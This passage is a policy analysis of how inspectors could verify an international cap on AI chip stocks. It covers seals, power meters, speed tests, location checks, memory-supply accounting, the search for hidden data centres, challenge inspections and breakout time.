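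Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If 0.1 per cent of an honest site's entries contain a clerical error, 299 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. With the 90-day update, the chance would rise to about 77 per cent just before each new report. A treaty that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon lead to many false accusations. A mismatch should instead prompt a larger sample, and an accusation only if that sample shows a pattern.

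### Labels, seals, signals and meters

There was no international freeze in early December 2026, so nobody was using these tools to enforce one. Some were in everyday use for other purposes, and others were still proposals.

| Tool | Status in 2026 | Reveals a missing chip? | Reveals an upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Makers and owners already use them | Yes | Yes, if the label is genuine |
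| Seals and cameras | In use at nuclear sites | Yes | Yes, if it involves opening or replacing equipment |
| Power meters | In use for billing | Only if many are missing | Only if it changes power use noticeably |
| Speed tests | Required for some chip exports to China | No | Yes, including unlocked capacity |
| Location checks | Proposed for treaties | Yes, if the chip has moved far | No |
| Secure on-chip reporting | Proposed for treaties | Yes, if the reports stop | Yes, if it covers the change |

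Serial numbers are cheap but easy to copy onto another chip. Seals make copying less useful, because an inspector can see whether anyone has opened the server since the last visit. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites around the world. Under the Iran deal, the agency could also use electronic seals that transmit their status to inspectors.

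Data centres would be harder to seal than a uranium store because technicians constantly open servers for repairs that don't involve the chips. Sealing the chips to their boards would let technicians make those repairs without an inspector. The spares pool could have ordinary seals, since nobody needs to touch it until a chip fails.

Power meters can detect a large upgrade. If the owner of the example site replaced every H100 with a B200, the computing equipment's rated power would rise from 14.7 to 20.8 megawatts. Replacing only 100 would add 0.4 per cent, which would disappear in the normal variation from hour to hour. A meter would miss even a complete switch to B100s, which use no more power than H100s, but a speed test would reveal it in minutes. (Inspectors should bring their own test program.)

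#### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret digital key, and the server times the reply:

maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

A reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the chip's location down to a region, but not to a building. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage, because inspectors need no access to the site and may learn only the chip's general location.

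The key is the weak point, because if somebody extracted it, another device could respond in the chip's place. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by the best-equipped governments. The check also would not detect an upgrade if the registered H100 responded from a shelf while a faster chip occupied its slot.

A more secure version would place a small processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report the chip's location and activity, or stop the chip from working without a licence. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards secure on-chip controls and expected robust versions to take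 two to five years.

Each government would also have to trust that the other had not built a secret way around the mechanism. A freeze that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, labels, seals and speed tests. This isn't a serious handicap for a stock cap, because inspectors only have to identify the chips, and on-chip reporting is most useful for showing what chips are doing.

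### Finding chips that nobody declared

A perfect system for declared sites would not stop a government that kept a second set of chips somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks:

1. Prevent monitored facilities from violating the agreement.
2. Make sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities.
3. Find the existing chips that are outside them.

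Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones don't become fundamentally harder when the forbidden activity needs less hardware. Inspectors who already monitor each declared chip can continue, and in the worst case they can have the power cut. New chips come from a few factories, where production could stop if tracking failed. But a hidden site becomes harder to find as it shrinks, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first.

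| Hidden site | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Small building with unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Could fit in a 12-metre container | 117 days |

Cooling equipment can reveal a large site. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres but may have a row of cooling towers beside it. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

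Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for reliable satellite detection comes from one open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

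By Epoch AI's figures, supporting equipment would roughly halve the number of H100s that 10 megawatts could power, but using B200s instead would bring the total back to between 7,300 and 9,100 H100-equivalents.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart are also sceptical about searching for buildings. They think it may work if inspectors only need to find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but otherwise prefer to track the chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them probably without AI chips, and separate sites may be able to train a model together.

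How much a missed site matters depends on what the freeze is meant to prevent. A hundred hidden sites with 1,000 H100s each would add 0.5 per cent to a world stock of 20 million, which might be acceptable under a freeze on the total. But just one such site could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within weeks. Repeating the Astra run would take that site about 104 years at 40 per cent of rated speed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, however, after five years the same chips could train an equally good model in about five months.

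### Factories and memory

Detection would be much easier if no new chips could reach a hidden site. Inspectors would then have to find only the chips that existed when the freeze began, which would slowly fail and could not be legally replaced.

Scher and colleagues would track AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared facility. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say a hidden factory would be much harder to build than a hidden data centre because the equipment is so large and complex. But they expect this barrier to weaken as less advanced chips become good enough for dangerous AI.

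Inspectors can check the reported number of finished chips against the supply of high-bandwidth memory. An H100 has five stacks of it. Suppose the memory makers report delivering a million stacks for H100s, and the packaging plants report 190,000 finished chips. Those chips account for 950,000 stacks, and the remaining 50,000 would be enough for another 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to subtract stacks in storage and those lost in failed chips before accusing anyone. Someone hiding the extra chips would have to falsify the memory makers' records as well as the packaging plants'.

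Factory gates are a good place to check chip deliveries. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors kept a constant watch on the exits of certain former missile plants. They could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, without going inside the plant. The same method would let inspectors count the chips leaving a factory without seeing how they are made. It would be less reliable for chips, which are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

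Under the draft, members may normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking machines need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can produce chips for much longer.

China is the main difficulty, because it already has its own chip factories and designers. Even with control over Taiwan's exports, inspectors would not know how many chips Huawei had made. They would need the same access to Chinese factories as to American and Taiwanese ones, probably before the baseline date, so that nobody could build up a secret stock during the negotiations.

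### Spies, informers and surprise visits

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites when registering existing chips. They expect governments to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding all the clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. This order makes sense because most AI chips are in relatively few places.

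How useful a source of evidence is often depends on the number of chips in a cluster. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power records as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but of little or no use for clusters of 100. Black-market monitoring is most useful below 100,000 chips. Sales records and whistleblowers are useful at every size above the 16-chip limit. Checks on power use might include visits to aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a large data centre.

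Small sites have fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 64 per cent if 50 people know and 18 per cent if ten do. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and the real figure could be close to zero in a country that imprisons informers. The draft would require governments to protect whistleblowers and their relatives from retaliation and offer them asylum. It would also void any term in an employment contract that bans reporting violations.

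Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can only identify a suspicious building, so inspectors have to check what is inside. The draft provides for challenge inspections, in which the host government must open a site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request. During the wait, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The limit of 20 inspections a year in each country may be enough to follow up good intelligence, but it would be far too low for searching thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

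Inspection under the Iran deal was much slower. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it first had to explain why and ask for clarification. If that failed, it could request access. The process could then take 24 days: 14 for the two sides to reach an arrangement, seven for the deal's Joint Commission to advise, and three for Iran to comply. Inspectors can find traces of uranium weeks later, but 1,000 H100s would fit on a lorry, so after 24 days they might find only empty racks and a large electricity supply.

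Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could not veto an inspection, because five votes were enough if the commission's eight members didn't agree. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus on its Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. This seems a serious flaw, since they are the two countries that most need to check each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better model, in which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its own council vote to stop it.

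### How much warning there would be

Inspections are useful only if they give other countries time to act before a breakout succeeds. For a training run, breakout time is roughly:

breakout time = time to prepare the chips + FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of rated speed achieved)

The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A freeze at present levels would give much less warning of a large training run. If China could use all of its estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents at 40 per cent of rated speed, a run the size of Astra's would take three weeks. No country could connect all its chips that efficiently. With a tenth of them, the run would take about seven months. A run ten times as large would take seven months even with all 1.8 million.

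If a country expelled inspectors from its declared sites, rivals would probably know within a day. They would then have weeks or months to respond, depending on how large a training run they feared. A hidden site gives no such warning, so rivals would have only whatever time remained once someone discovered it.

Breakout time, measured by growth in the stock, depends mainly on factory capacity. At the late-2025 pace of four million H100-equivalents a quarter, the world's chipmakers could add 10 per cent to a stock of 20 million in six weeks. If factories could make only the 400,000 a year needed for replacements, the same increase would take five years. A country that left the treaty could try to restart idle production lines, so the real time would be between the two. Dismantling surplus lines would lengthen breakout time more reliably than sealing them.

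Scher and colleagues also consider destroying existing chips, which would slow breakout further. They think monitoring makes this unnecessary and that the loss of useful AI services would be too great. That seems reasonable, especially since hidden chips would matter more if the declared stock shrank.

### What inspectors would have to see

Companies and governments will object that inspections are good cover for spying. The strength of this objection depends on what the treaty limits. Under a stock cap, inspectors have to read labels, count slots and run speed tests, but they don't need to see a model's weights, its training data or the names of customers. An operator could screen off the network equipment and let an inspector look only at the server chosen for inspection.

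The register would still reveal how many chips a company has, where they are and how they are connected, and a rival could use this to guess the company's plans. Failure reports would show which chip models are unreliable. Governments may worry more about the addresses, because an attacker could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets. Scher and colleagues say that bringing chips together makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

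AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for much closer inspection. Inspectors would work alongside staff at AI companies and data centres, question them, examine hardware and research projects, and use digital records. The article compares training in secret under these conditions to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. Secret training probably would be that hard to hide at declared sites, and a limit on training would need similar inspections. For a stock cap, however, most of this access would expose trade secrets without improving the count.

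Staff interviews, unlike checks of the declared stock, can reveal chips at other addresses. An account from a technician who has installed more servers than the register lists is more useful to an inspector than checking another hundred serial numbers. Interviews could cover only equipment and deliveries, not what the models do.

Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest case. The draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. An outright exemption would be dangerous because, even if it covered just 1 per cent of the world's chips, governments could hide 200,000 H100-equivalents and add to them whenever they liked.

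A better compromise would be for inspectors to stay at the gate of a military site, where they could record every delivery of AI chips and take failed chips away for destruction without entering the building. They would still have to rely on the host government's declaration of what was inside on the baseline date, supported by sales records and their own governments' intelligence. This is weaker than inspecting the racks, but it would stop a declared military stock from growing unnoticed, and both governments might accept it.
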